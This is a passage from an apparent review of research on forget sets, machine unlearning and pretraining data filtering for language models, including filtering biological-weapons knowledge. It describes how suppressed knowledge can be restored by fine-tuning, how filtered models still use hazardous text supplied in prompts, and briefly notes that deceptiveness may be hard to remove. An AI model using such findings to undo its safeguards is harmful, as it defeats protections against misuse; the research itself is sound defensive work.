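More wordings could also mean more text about each person, so *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) kept the number of exposures about equal and varied only the contexts. The facts were 100 pairs of symbols, placed in sequences from ten templates. Depending on the run, each fact appeared in one to nine of the templates during training. The models always learned to recall the facts in the templates where they had seen them. But when each fact had appeared in only one or two templates, recall in the other templates failed in two of the three set-ups, and longer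 training didn't fix it.

Variety also slowed learning. After 3,000 steps, the models trained on a moderate number of templates did best, and those trained on the most templates caught up only later. So the number of exposures a fact needs depends on how long training lasts and what the model must do with the fact.

The choice of test therefore matters when measuring what a forget set has captured. Suppose five differently worded pages state a fact and a developer removes four of them. The retrained model might fail every question about the fact, which would give a captured fraction near 1, but still complete the sentence from the remaining page word for word. Mixing questions into pretraining can also change the result. In *Part 3.2*, models trained on biographies and questions together answered more than 85% of questions correctly from a single wording of each biography.

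### Thresholds in a mixed corpus

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 70 million parameters on a mix of ordinary web pages and 320,000 invented biographies. When biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, the models recalled almost none of the details. Above about 30%, recall climbed steadily. At a 20% share, recall stayed near zero even when the models trained for 16 times as long and each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

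A larger model crossed its threshold more suddenly. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, its recall was close to zero when the biographies made up 30% of the text but reached 80% when they made up 40%.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model has a limited capacity M and does best if it spends each unit where it lowers the training loss most. Loss on web text falls roughly as

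$$F(M) = C + A\,M^{-\alpha}$$

so one more unit of capacity spent on web text lowers it by αA·M^(−α−1). That benefit shrinks as the model grows. A unit spent on storing a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up. A fact is worth storing only when its frequency beats the benefit from web text, so for facts that make up a small part of the corpus, the threshold frequency is

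$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

To check this, they varied how often each of 10,000 biographies appeared in training and measured the frequency below which each model's accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, compared with a predicted exponent of 1.28. At the measured rate, a model with ten times as many parameters can learn a fact that appears about one-fourteenth as often. They found a similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on questions about real people and things, using Wikipedia page views in place of frequency.

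These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Chang and colleagues, whose models gained something from a single exposure. That gain was a small rise in probability, which falls short of a correct answer. A 7-billion-parameter model also has far more room for 120 passages than a 70-million-parameter model has for 320,000 biographies. The number of exposures a fact needs depends on the size of the model, the amount and kind of other text, the variety of wordings, and the test.

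### Deleting some of the documents

If facts have thresholds, a forget set only has to bring a fact below its threshold, so it can miss some of the documents that state the fact. One overlooked page about the Beinecke Library would therefore matter less, because a single exposure raises the probability of the right date only a little, and the gain then fades.

Larger models can learn a fact from fewer documents, so more of those documents must be deleted to keep them from learning it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 documents state a fact and that a small model needs 400 of them to learn it. Deleting 700 leaves 300, which is too few for the small model. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same corpus, would need only about 28, so it would still learn the fact from the remaining 300. To prevent that, the developer would have to find and delete more than 970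 of the 1,000.

The effect of deleting text also depends on what the developer replaces it with. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model that learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When they removed three quarters of the people and repeated the rest more often, recall over the full set rose to 23.5%, so the model must have learned nearly everyone who was left. Keeping 56% of the people raised recall to 39.8%. When they kept 62.5%, the model saw each person too rarely, and recall fell back to near zero.

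Removing half the documents on an unwanted subject, then repeating the other half to keep the subject's share of the corpus constant, could increase a model's knowledge of that subject. A developer seems unlikely to do this on purpose, but it might happen by accident in a pipeline that fixes the share of each broad category, such as chemistry, and samples more heavily from the documents left after filtering.

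### Learning a rule without its examples

Linguists have run the clearest experiments on how deleting training data affects the rules a model learns. Grammar suits these experiments because a program can find every sentence with a given construction, so nobody has to judge whether a page teaches it.

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training*, removed the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction from a corpus and trained language models on the rest. They then tested whether the models still preferred grammatical sentences of that kind to ungrammatical ones. They repeated this for a wide range of constructions, using both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network. Both did surprisingly well. The transformers were better at predicting text in general, but they were no better at working out the missing constructions.

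*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studies an odd English pattern, found in phrases such as "a beautiful five days", where "a" is used with a plural noun instead of a singular one. Misra and Mahowald deleted every sentence with this pattern from a corpus roughly as large as the speech a child might hear, then trained new models on the rest. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, and the models still learned the real pattern better than scrambled versions of it. Further deletions suggested that the models had learned it from related phrases such as "a few days".

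A forget set containing every direct example of the construction had a captured fraction below one, meaning that it accounted for only part of the ability. The model learned the rest from sentences that a search for phrases like "a beautiful five days" would not have found. Removing those sentences too would have damaged much of the model's ordinary English.

The slope experiments of Gu and colleagues suggest the opposite. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked slope problems of their own, using coordinates from 0 to 99. They then mixed the collection with ordinary web text in various proportions. As with the biographies, small models scored close to zero until the collection's proportion passed a threshold, and then improved quickly. Below the threshold, the subtraction and division in the other mathematical pages did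 not make up for the shortage of slope problems.

So a procedure can depend on its direct examples, at least in a model of 70 million parameters. Such a model may be too weak at arithmetic to combine the steps of a slope calculation, whereas related phrases are enough for a grammatical pattern because the grammar is simpler. A larger model that already subtracts and divides well might need only the definition of a slope, so it would depend more on that fact and less on worked examples.

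### Facts without worked examples

Many harmful tasks would need both facts and a method for combining them. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small world where they could withhold either the facts or the method separately. It has 64 objects and eight relations. Each fact identifies the object reached by following one relation from a given starting object. Solving a problem means following a chain of relations from a given object and identifying the object at the end.

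The training data included every fact on its own. It also included worked solutions, which follow a chain of facts step by step, but these used only some of the facts. Each test chain contained at least one fact that had never appeared in a worked solution, so the model had to apply the method to a fact it had learned separately.

Models trained on a mixture of single facts and worked solutions did better than models trained on either alone. Huang and colleagues found the same with simple English sentences about 32 people and their relationships. The models learned to use a fact in a chain even if it appeared in no worked solution. But the transfer was incomplete, since the best accuracy of any mixture fell as more facts were withheld from the worked solutions.

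Surprisingly, longer chains called for a larger proportion of single facts, not a smaller one. In a simplified version of the model, the best weight for single facts is approximately

$$\beta = \frac{1}{2 - z + \sqrt{z^2 - z + 1}}, \qquad z = L(1-q)$$

where L is the length of the chain and q is the share of facts missing from the worked solutions. If q is 0.3, the best weight is 0.54 for chains of two steps and 0.60 for chains of four. If 60% of the facts are missing, the weight for four steps falls to 0.56. Long solutions give the model plenty of practice at following a chain, and facts then become the scarcer resource.

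This suggests that a forget set should include the documents that state a dangerous fact, since a model can't apply a method to a fact it hasn't learned. Deleting every worked example that uses the fact may not be enough if the model can learn the fact from one page and the method from harmless examples elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues also trained 150-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of real mathematical text, a mix of general web pages about mathematics and worked solutions. They then measured the models' loss on the solutions to GSM8K problems (lower is better).

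| Share of worked solutions | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 80% | 2.148 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

Removing all the worked solutions raised the loss from 1.608 to 1.785, a modest increase for removing a whole category of text. Removing the web pages hurt the model far more, partly because it then trained on the same 277 million tokens about 36 times. Loss is a poor measure of the ability to solve problems because it covers every word of the solution, so a lower loss may partly reflect learning how such solutions are usually laid out.

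### Training with and without code

Ruis and colleagues found that code was over-represented among the documents with the most influence on reasoning, but couldn't tell what the models got from it. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of code by training models with and without it, at sizes from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Compared with training on text alone, their best recipe produced relative increases of 8.2% in scores on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% in scores on world knowledge.

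Training on text alone would therefore remove about 7.6% of the reasoning score. The loss could be larger after correcting for guesses. For example, if the score with code were 50% on a four-option test, it would fall by 3.8 of the 25 points above chance, a captured fraction of 0.15. That is still a small effect for removing one of the largest and most easily recognised categories of text. It fits the idea that reasoning has diffuse support, with many kinds of document able to replace each other.

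The gain in world knowledge is harder to explain, because code shouldn't help a model recall facts if it teaches only procedures. Code may improve something more general, such as keeping track of what refers to what, or the repositories may contain many facts in comments and documentation. Either way, the experiment supports a link between code and reasoning but doesn't show that the link is specific to reasoning.

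### Delaying a skill or preventing it

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides the main evidence that a small set of documents can matter for general skills. It traced attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, back to particular training samples. Removing a small share of the most influential samples changed when certain general-purpose heads emerged during training. If many tasks rely on the same head, a few samples could affect all of them.

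But removing samples may only delay a skill. Suppose a head normally forms at step 1,000, and removing the samples delays it until step 1,500. A test at step 1,200 would give a captured fraction of 1, but a test at the end of training would give zero, because the remaining documents would eventually have taught the skill, as diffuse dependence predicts. To test whether removing a forget set prevents a skill, researchers have to train the reduced model until the skill appears or they have used the budget for a full training run.

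Other controlled experiments contain examples of both outcomes. When Huang and colleagues held back the worked solutions for the first 4,000 of 10,000 steps and then supplied them at a faster rate, the late start did little damage, with a final loss of 1.771 instead of 1.744. In Behnia and colleagues' experiments, models that had seen each fact in only one or two contexts usually didn't recover at all. They had enough capacity, since models of the same size succeeded on more varied data, but training had led them to a solution that worked only in familiar contexts.

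A delay in learning can also grow gradually until it amounts to prevention. Gu and colleagues reduced the share of biographies in the training text of their 70-million-parameter models and measured how many steps the models took to reach a given level of recall. As the share fell from 80% to about 40%, the number of steps rose in proportion, so halving the share doubled the training time. Below that, the number rose much faster, and at 25% the models needed more than twice as many steps as an exponential curve predicted. They could still learn the biographies at that share, but no developer would pay for the extra training.

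Attention heads that serve many tasks would probably still form after the forget set is removed, because the text that encourages them is so common. A model might not learn a narrow laboratory technique that has only a few hundred relevant documents. For such a skill, a removal that only slows learning could be enough to keep the model from acquiring it, provided that nobody trains a later model for longer or on a corpus with more text about the subject.

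### What small models can't predict

Most of these experiments use models that are tiny by current standards. Behnia and colleagues' networks have four layers and represent each symbol with 32 numbers, and the largest models in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments have about half a billion parameters. Only the OLMo work, *Hubble* and a few of Gu and colleagues' runs use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

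Invented text is also simpler than real text. Each detail in a synthetic biography is random, so a model can't guess it from the rest of the corpus. Some real facts are similarly arbitrary, such as the Beinecke's opening date, but many support one another, and a model may need fewer direct statements of each. Gu and colleagues expect sharp thresholds to be harder to see in a source like Wikipedia, where some things are much easier to learn than others, although each fact or procedure could still have its own threshold.

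Model size matters more for a forget set, because tests on small models tend to overstate how much the set will remove from a full-sized one. Small models need more examples to learn a fact and are worse at assembling a skill from its parts, so a small model that fails after a deletion may be failing because it is weak, not because the forget set is good. Gu and colleagues warn that small models can give little or no indication of what larger ones will learn from a small body of text. A developer should therefore repeat the test at several sizes to see how quickly the fraction of the knowledge that the forget set captures falls as models grow.

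## Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts from the finished model and briefly adjusts its parameters, which takes less compute than retraining. Besides the forget set, the developer supplies a retain set of text that represents what the model should keep.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, describe the usual method as minimising the sum of two losses:

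$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The retain loss, weighted by α, is normally the training loss on the retain set, which is low when the model predicts that text well. The forget loss depends on the method. In gradient ascent, it is the training loss on the forget set with the sign reversed, so every step makes the right answer less probable. SimNPO also makes the right answer less probable, but makes smaller updates once the probability is low. Refusal training trains the model to answer "I don't know".

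These steps act on particular examples, and how far their effect spreads depends partly on how the model learned the target. If it learned a fact from thousands of pages in different contexts, it may be able to produce the answer in several ways, and the steps may block only some of them. If it learned a skill from text that also taught it much else, the two losses conflict. A large α may then preserve the target skill, while a small one lets harmless abilities deteriorate.

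### Common facts and rare facts

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether common facts are harder to unlearn. They trained GPT-2 models with 20 million to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies. The biographies of one sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wordings. The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, and from these they learned to answer questions about the rest. By the end of training they were about 80% accurate, whether the person's biography appeared often or rarely in the training text.

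The researchers then made the models unlearn one detail, such as the employer, for either the common or the rare people. They tested the models by asking questions about that detail and by having them complete sentences from the biographies, such as "Wayne Natalie Schneider was born on". They scored both tests by how closely the output matched the right words.

In the smallest model, gradient ascent brought the score on questions about employers below 20% for both groups. The sentence-completion score started close to 99%, and after unlearning it was about 20 points higher for the common people than for the rare ones. Common people were also harder to unlearn in the larger models and with SimNPO. With refusal training, the completion score never fell below 98% for either group, so the models learned a new reply without losing the fact.

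Because the details are random, a model that had never seen a person's biography could only guess the employer and would fail both tests. Complete removal would give the same result. However, the forget set contained only questions that the models had never trained on, so leaving it out of training would have changed nothing. The models had learned the facts from the biographies, which the unlearning step never used.

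For OLMo-7B, Krishnan and colleagues used real questions about capital cities, book authors and a mixture of Wikipedia facts. They sorted the questions by how often the two names in each fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the model's training corpus. This count is much like the fact frequencies of Kandpal and colleagues.

| Questions | Median count, rare group | Median count, common group |
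|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |
| Mixed Wikipedia facts | 226 | 185,913 |

"Rare" is relative here. The capital of Aruba is in the rare group, although "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" appear together more than 44,000 times, compared with about 28 million times for "China" and "Beijing".

The researchers unlearned either the rare or the common group, with a middle group as the retain set, and again used two tests. In one, they asked the model reworded questions and scored its generated answers. In the other, they showed the model a question with its answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. For the same damage to general ability, the scores for generated answers fell further for the rare facts than for the common ones. When the scores for the common facts fell as far, the true-or-false score stayed at 99%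 or above. A model could therefore stop naming Beijing as the capital of China and still rate "True" as more likely than "False" when shown that answer.

The true-or-false test has two flaws. All the answers shown are correct, so a model that habitually chose "True" would pass, and one of the ten worked examples in the prompt has the wrong label. But scores on the same test fell for the rare facts, so such a habit can't explain the whole difference. Krishnan and colleagues also report that the disagreement between probability-based and generated-answer tests grows with model size. Their evidence comes from the GPT-2 models. The larger ones kept more of the biographies but failed the questions, and both of those tests score generated text rather than probabilities.

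How well a fact can be unlearned depends on how it was worded in training as well as how often it appeared. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that unlearning worked better on facts a model had learned from paraphrased descriptions, and that it was hard to unlearn a single fact from a longer chunk of text. In the GPT-2 experiment, the people who appeared more often had more wordings as well as more copies, so the extra variety didn't make up for the repetition.

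### Memorised and entangled examples

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found that the most memorised examples were the hardest to unlearn. This seems to contradict the results for common facts, because models tend to memorise examples that are unusual. Zhao and colleagues worked with image classifiers, and measured memorisation much as Zhang and colleagues did for text, by comparing models that had and hadn't trained on each image. They unlearned sets of 3,000 images with low, medium or high memorisation and compared each result with a model retrained without the same images:

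$$\text{score} = (1-d_{\text{forget}})(1-d_{\text{retain}})(1-d_{\text{test}})$$

Each d is the gap in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on one group of images. If the gaps are 10 points on the forget set and 5 points on each of the other two groups, the score is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81.

A model retrained without the barely memorised images still labels most of them correctly, because it has learned from others like them. The original model does too, so for these images it is best to leave the model unchanged. Methods that teach the model random new labels did badly on these images because they made it forget what a retrained model would know. The same methods did well on the highly memorised images, which a retrained model often gets wrong.

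The results contradict each other because the two papers define success differently. Krishnan and colleagues wanted the model to lose the fact, which is harder when the fact is common. Zhao and colleagues wanted the model to match one trained without the forget set, which is trivial when other examples teach the same thing.

Sorting the forget set by memorisation also improved the results. On a standard set of small photographs, training the model further on the retain set scored 0.849. Unlearning the forget set in three random parts lowered the score to 0.712, but using three parts sorted by memorisation raised it to 0.937. Leaving the least memorised part alone and choosing a suitable method for each of the others gave 0.965.

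Every method also did worse when the forget and retain sets were more entangled, meaning that the model represented their images in more similar ways. Zhao and colleagues measured entanglement by dividing the spread of the representations within each set by the distance between the sets. Random relabelling declined most as entanglement rose, and they suspect that training the model to mislabel one image also changes its labels for similar images in the retain set. Procedures seem likely to be similarly hard to remove from language models, since a dangerous calculation uses the same arithmetic as a harmless one, but this experiment didn't test that.

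Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, tested unlearning on a 220-million-parameter language model that translated between English and German. They trained one copy on about 4.6 million sentence pairs and another on the same pairs plus six potential forget sets of 512 examples each. Three sets contained random strings of ten characters, unlike anything else in the corpus (out-of-distribution data), and the other three contained ordinary sentence pairs (in-distribution data). For each kind, one set appeared once in training, one ten times and one 100 times.

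Gradient ascent on the random strings hardly affected translation, but gradient ascent on the sentence pairs quickly reduced translation quality. The copy that had never seen the forget sets translated well, so the damage came from the unlearning method and not from the loss of 512 sentences. Baluta and colleagues found that the model also forgot similar sentences it had trained on, but was almost unaffected on similar sentences from outside the training data. They used no retain set, and suggest that unlearning ordinary sentences might require one.

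Some of the difficulty of unlearning an example may come from how a particular model stores it. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) chose easy and hard forget sets by examining the model's internal circuits before any unlearning. Across five methods, the hard sets lowered unlearning effectiveness by 14.1 points and the easy sets raised it by 3.3.

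### Unlearning a skill

Studies tend to examine the unlearning of either facts or skills, and they use different models, methods and tests, so their results don't show which is harder to remove. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares twelve methods but leaves comparing data deletion with capability removal to future work.

Unlearning can make skills appear to vanish. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web text and arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. One method pushed the model towards giving every next word the same probability on forget examples. It left accuracy at 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set, left accuracy at 6.8% and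 62%, respectively.

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to suppress maths, Python coding and comprehension in seven languages. On most of these tasks, their best method lowered the model's score on the chosen skill by more than 80% of its original value and its scores on other abilities by less than 10%. The method detects from the model's internal activity when a question calls for the skill and then abstains, so the skill remains in the model.

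In *Reveal and Release* (2025), unlearning reduced a model's score on a set of programming problems to zero. The forget set was the model's own answers to a small collection of programming exercises, and the retain set was primary-school maths problems. The model had never trained on those answers, so a model retrained without them would program just as well, and the captured fraction of this forget set is zero. A large drop in score after unlearning is therefore not evidence that a skill depended on few documents.

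Unlearning can also damage skills that nobody meant to remove. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that when researchers targeted hazardous knowledge with NPO, a method closely related to SimNPO, accuracy fell to zero on every mathematical benchmark they tried, while RMU did less harm.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) attributes such failures to internal representations that harmful and harmless abilities share. Its method changes only the representations specific to the unwanted facts. The paper claims more than 30 times the robustness of earlier methods with 30 times less disruption, on facts from WMDP. WMDP is a proxy benchmark that tests harmless knowledge close to hazardous subjects such as biological weapons. The method works because a fact's representations are fairly rare. According to the paper, tendencies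 such as deceptiveness will probably be harder to remove, because their representations are common across the training text. A widely used procedure such as subtraction would probably be hard to remove for the same reason.

### Why an unlearning run can fail

A model may still be able to do a task after unlearning, as mostly happened when Matlin and colleagues unlearned influential documents topic by topic. One possible reason is that the forget set was incomplete. Another is that the method suppressed the ability on some prompts without removing it. The ability may also depend on shared text, which teaches harmless things too and which no forget set limited to the subject would include.

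A forget set can be incomplete even if it contains every statement of a fact, because the model may infer the fact from others, as with Honolulu and Hawaii. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats the model's related facts as a network and looks for a small set of links whose removal would cut every route to the target. Unlearning those supporting facts removed the target much more thoroughly than unlearning only the target.

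But adding more documents doesn't always help. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) found that RMU worked almost as well with a random 5% of the WMDP biology forget set as with the whole set, given enough passes over the smaller set. Deleting a random 5% of those documents before training would presumably have had little effect, because the model would have learned much the same things from the other 95%. RMU seems to generalise from the documents, using them as examples of what to suppress.

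*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes using "untraining" for removing the influence of the forget set itself and "unlearning" for removing everything of the kind the set exemplifies. The captured fraction is the right standard for untraining. A method that generalises may remove more than that fraction, as with the programming problems.

The most useful comparison for a model after unlearning is with a model trained without the same forget set. In a hypothetical example, the original model scores 65% on a four-option test, where random guessing would score 25%.

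| Unlearned model | Model trained without the set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 30% | The set captured most of the ability, but the method failed to remove it |
| 55% | 55% | The set captured little of the ability |
| 30% | 55% | The method suppressed something that the remaining text would still have taught |
| 30% | 30% | The method either removed the ability or hid it well |

If both models score 55%, the method isn't the cause, but the forget set could be incomplete or the ability could depend on shared text. The developer can find out which by adding the missing documents on the subject to the forget set and retraining without it. If the score then falls towards 25% while other abilities hold steady, the first set was incomplete. If the score falls only when general text is also removed, the ability depends on shared text.

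If both score 30%, the test can't show whether the ability is gone. Further training can often bring back knowledge that a method has only suppressed. Lee and colleagues took models that knew Korean or, in the arithmetic version, multiplication and division, and trained them to copy the outputs of a model that had never seen that material. The copies' outputs became almost identical to those of the model they copied, but when all the models were then trained on the forget set, the copies learned the missing ability much faster. Networks that started from random parameters and were trained to copy the same outputs learned it about as slowly as the model they copied. The first copies' old parameters must have kept something that their outputs didn't reveal, so a developer should compare how quickly the models relearn as well as what they answer.

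Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that a method should be called machine unlearning only if it aims to match a model trained without a specified forget set. By that standard, a model may keep a fact that also appears elsewhere in its training data, but must lose any general skill it learned only from the forget set. Training a full-sized model for comparison is often too expensive, so Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute if it is explicitly stated, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the forget set entered training. Comparisons with small models tend to overestimate how much is lost by leaving out the forget set. A saved copy works if the forget set is a collection added late in training, but if it covers a subject scattered across the web, there may be no copy from before the model was trained on it.

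## Removing hazardous text before training

Filtering is the most direct test of a forget set, because the model never trains on the removed text. If the model can still do the task, the remaining text was enough to learn it from, and the failure can't be due to a flawed unlearning method. But each forget set needs its own training run.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. They paid for several training runs under a computing contract worth $476,000. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and a final stage of 50 billion included many more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions.

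### A keyword list and a classifier

To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 papers that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had collected on subjects close to biological weapons, including papers the makers used to write the test questions. They set some aside for checking and had a language model go through the other 15,231 and list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained. Some were narrow, such as the names of particular viruses, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", appear throughout biology and medicine.

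The strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms. That was 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the first stage and 9.36% of the 89 million in the later stage.

A second version passed the matching documents to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled texts, and removed only those that scored above a threshold. The weak filter used the keyword list alone in the first stage and added the classifier in the later stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The filter replaced these with documents that contained the keywords but passed the classifier, so the training data still contained plenty of biology. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so a filtered model couldn't do worse just because it had trained for less time, as might have happened in Kandpal and colleagues' experiment.

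O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt contained the question and all four answers. In the fill-in test, the prompt contained only the question, and the researchers counted whichever of the four answers the model gave the highest probability, corrected for length, as its choice. Chance is 25% on both tests, so captured fractions can be calculated directly from the scores.

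| First stage | Later stage | Multiple choice | Captured | Fill-in | Captured | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | – | 36.3% | – | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.4% | 0.42 | 24.4% | 1.05 | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 0.50 | 26.8% | 0.84 | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 0.43 | 25.7% | 0.93 | 43.9% |
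| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 0.35 | 25.2% | 0.98 | 43.2% |

The captured fraction of 1.05 means the model scored slightly below chance. With 1,076 questions in the fill-in test, luck alone can move a score by more than a point, so the differences between the four filters are too small to rank them. The gap between the two tests is much larger. The strong filter eliminated all the knowledge the fill-in test could detect, but less than half of what the multiple-choice test could detect.

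### Guessing from the answers

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when O'Brien and colleagues showed them the answer choices without the questions. All three guessed correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, so the researchers dropped those from the multiple-choice test, leaving 868.

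Some shortcuts must have survived in the remaining 868 questions. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the three guessers, got about 696 of the full set right without seeing the questions. Subtracting the 405 leaves about 291 correct guesses, or 33.5% of the 868, which is close to the filtered models' scores. If a model that knew none of the relevant biology would score 33.5% instead of 25%, the strong filter's captured fraction would be 0.80 instead of 0.42. This correction is probably too large, because Llama 3.3 is ten times larger than the filtered models and may have used its own knowledge of biology to rule out answers. Still, the true fraction is likely higher than 0.42, and the fill-in test is the better guide to it.

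The filtered models could also have done badly because the filter had removed multiple-choice practice questions along with the biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two of the models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing keyword matches. The unfiltered model improved from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at about 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain it.

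Relearning tests give similar evidence. The filtered models were fine-tuned on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and were more than ten times as resistant as models protected after training had been in earlier studies. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on hazardous text. Circuit breaking had only suppressed knowledge that the filtered models mostly never learned.

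The fine-tuning amounted to two passes through papers that included the question writers' sources. This should have worked well if a handful of documents were enough to teach each fact. It didn't, which is consistent with the frequency counts, where models rarely learned a fact from a few documents. The same papers might have taught the model more if they had been in its pretraining data.

### Information in the prompt

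Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers that would be hard for a non-expert but trivial for someone with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

This is consistent with the filter having removed facts but not procedures. Models learn to find an answer in a passage and match it to one of four options from text of every kind, and the remaining 90% of the corpus contained plenty of such text. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model impaired its use of the abstracts, but none of the defences worked when the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

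The limitation matters for models that can search the web, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool may not need the model much.

### How wide a region the filter removed

The fill-in scores don't show that the tested facts depended on few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, unlike toxic language, because such knowledge comes from only a small subset of training documents. The filtered text was a fairly small share of the corpus, at 8% or 9%, but it amounted to about 43 million documents for a test of 1,273 questions, or roughly 34,000 per question.

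Most of those documents can't have stated any of the tested facts. Deleting every page about libraries would make a model forget when the Beinecke opened, whether it had learned the date from five pages or 5,000. The filtering experiment likewise shows that the knowledge was somewhere in the removed documents and that the rest of the corpus couldn't replace it. A single large deletion can't show how many of the removed documents carried that knowledge.

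The second finding is still informative because some of the knowledge could have survived through inference from general biology, but almost none did on the fill-in test. So for the purposes of a forget set, these facts have concentrated dependence, provided that 43 million documents still counts as a small set.

Removing a much smaller set might have had the same effect, because the keyword list also matched many harmless documents. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it matched were hazardous. The list's precision in actual use was probably much lower, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web.

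O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a less cautious version of the classifier, which removed 0.94% of first-stage documents and 2.02% of later ones. By that standard, only about one in nine of the first-stage documents that the strong filter removed was hazardous. They released this model but left it out of their main tests. If it scored as low on hazardous knowledge as the strongly filtered model, the documents that carry the knowledge would be a set several times smaller than the one the strong filter removed. The results in the table are weak evidence for this, because adding the classifier put a lot of biology back into the training text without clearly restoring the model's knowledge.

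A filter at Anthropic captured less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained one model on the filtered corpus and another on an unfiltered corpus with the same number of documents. Accuracy on WMDP was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. They divide this drop by the unfiltered model's accuracy above chance, as the captured fraction does, and get 0.33.

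The captured fraction is imprecise because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. Each score has a stated error of 0.4 points, which alone puts the fraction anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.40. Chen and colleagues also used questions with all four answers visible, so some of those 8.7 points may have been guesses that no filter could have prevented.

### Filtering words instead of documents

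Removing whole documents is often too coarse. An article about hydroponic farming may contain one sentence on how clean growing conditions reduce the risk of salmonella. A document-level filter for medical text must either leave that sentence in the corpus or remove the whole article, including its text on hydroponics.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether removing only the offending words works better than removing whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

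They first identified medical words with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as "references to health". They labelled a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring words with weaker activation, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count and not just "catheter". Labelling a full corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens from it.

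They then filtered the training text in three ways. Document filtering dropped whole documents. Loss masking left the medical words in the model's input but didn't train it to predict them. Token removal didn't train the model to predict them either, and it replaced them in the input with a placeholder.

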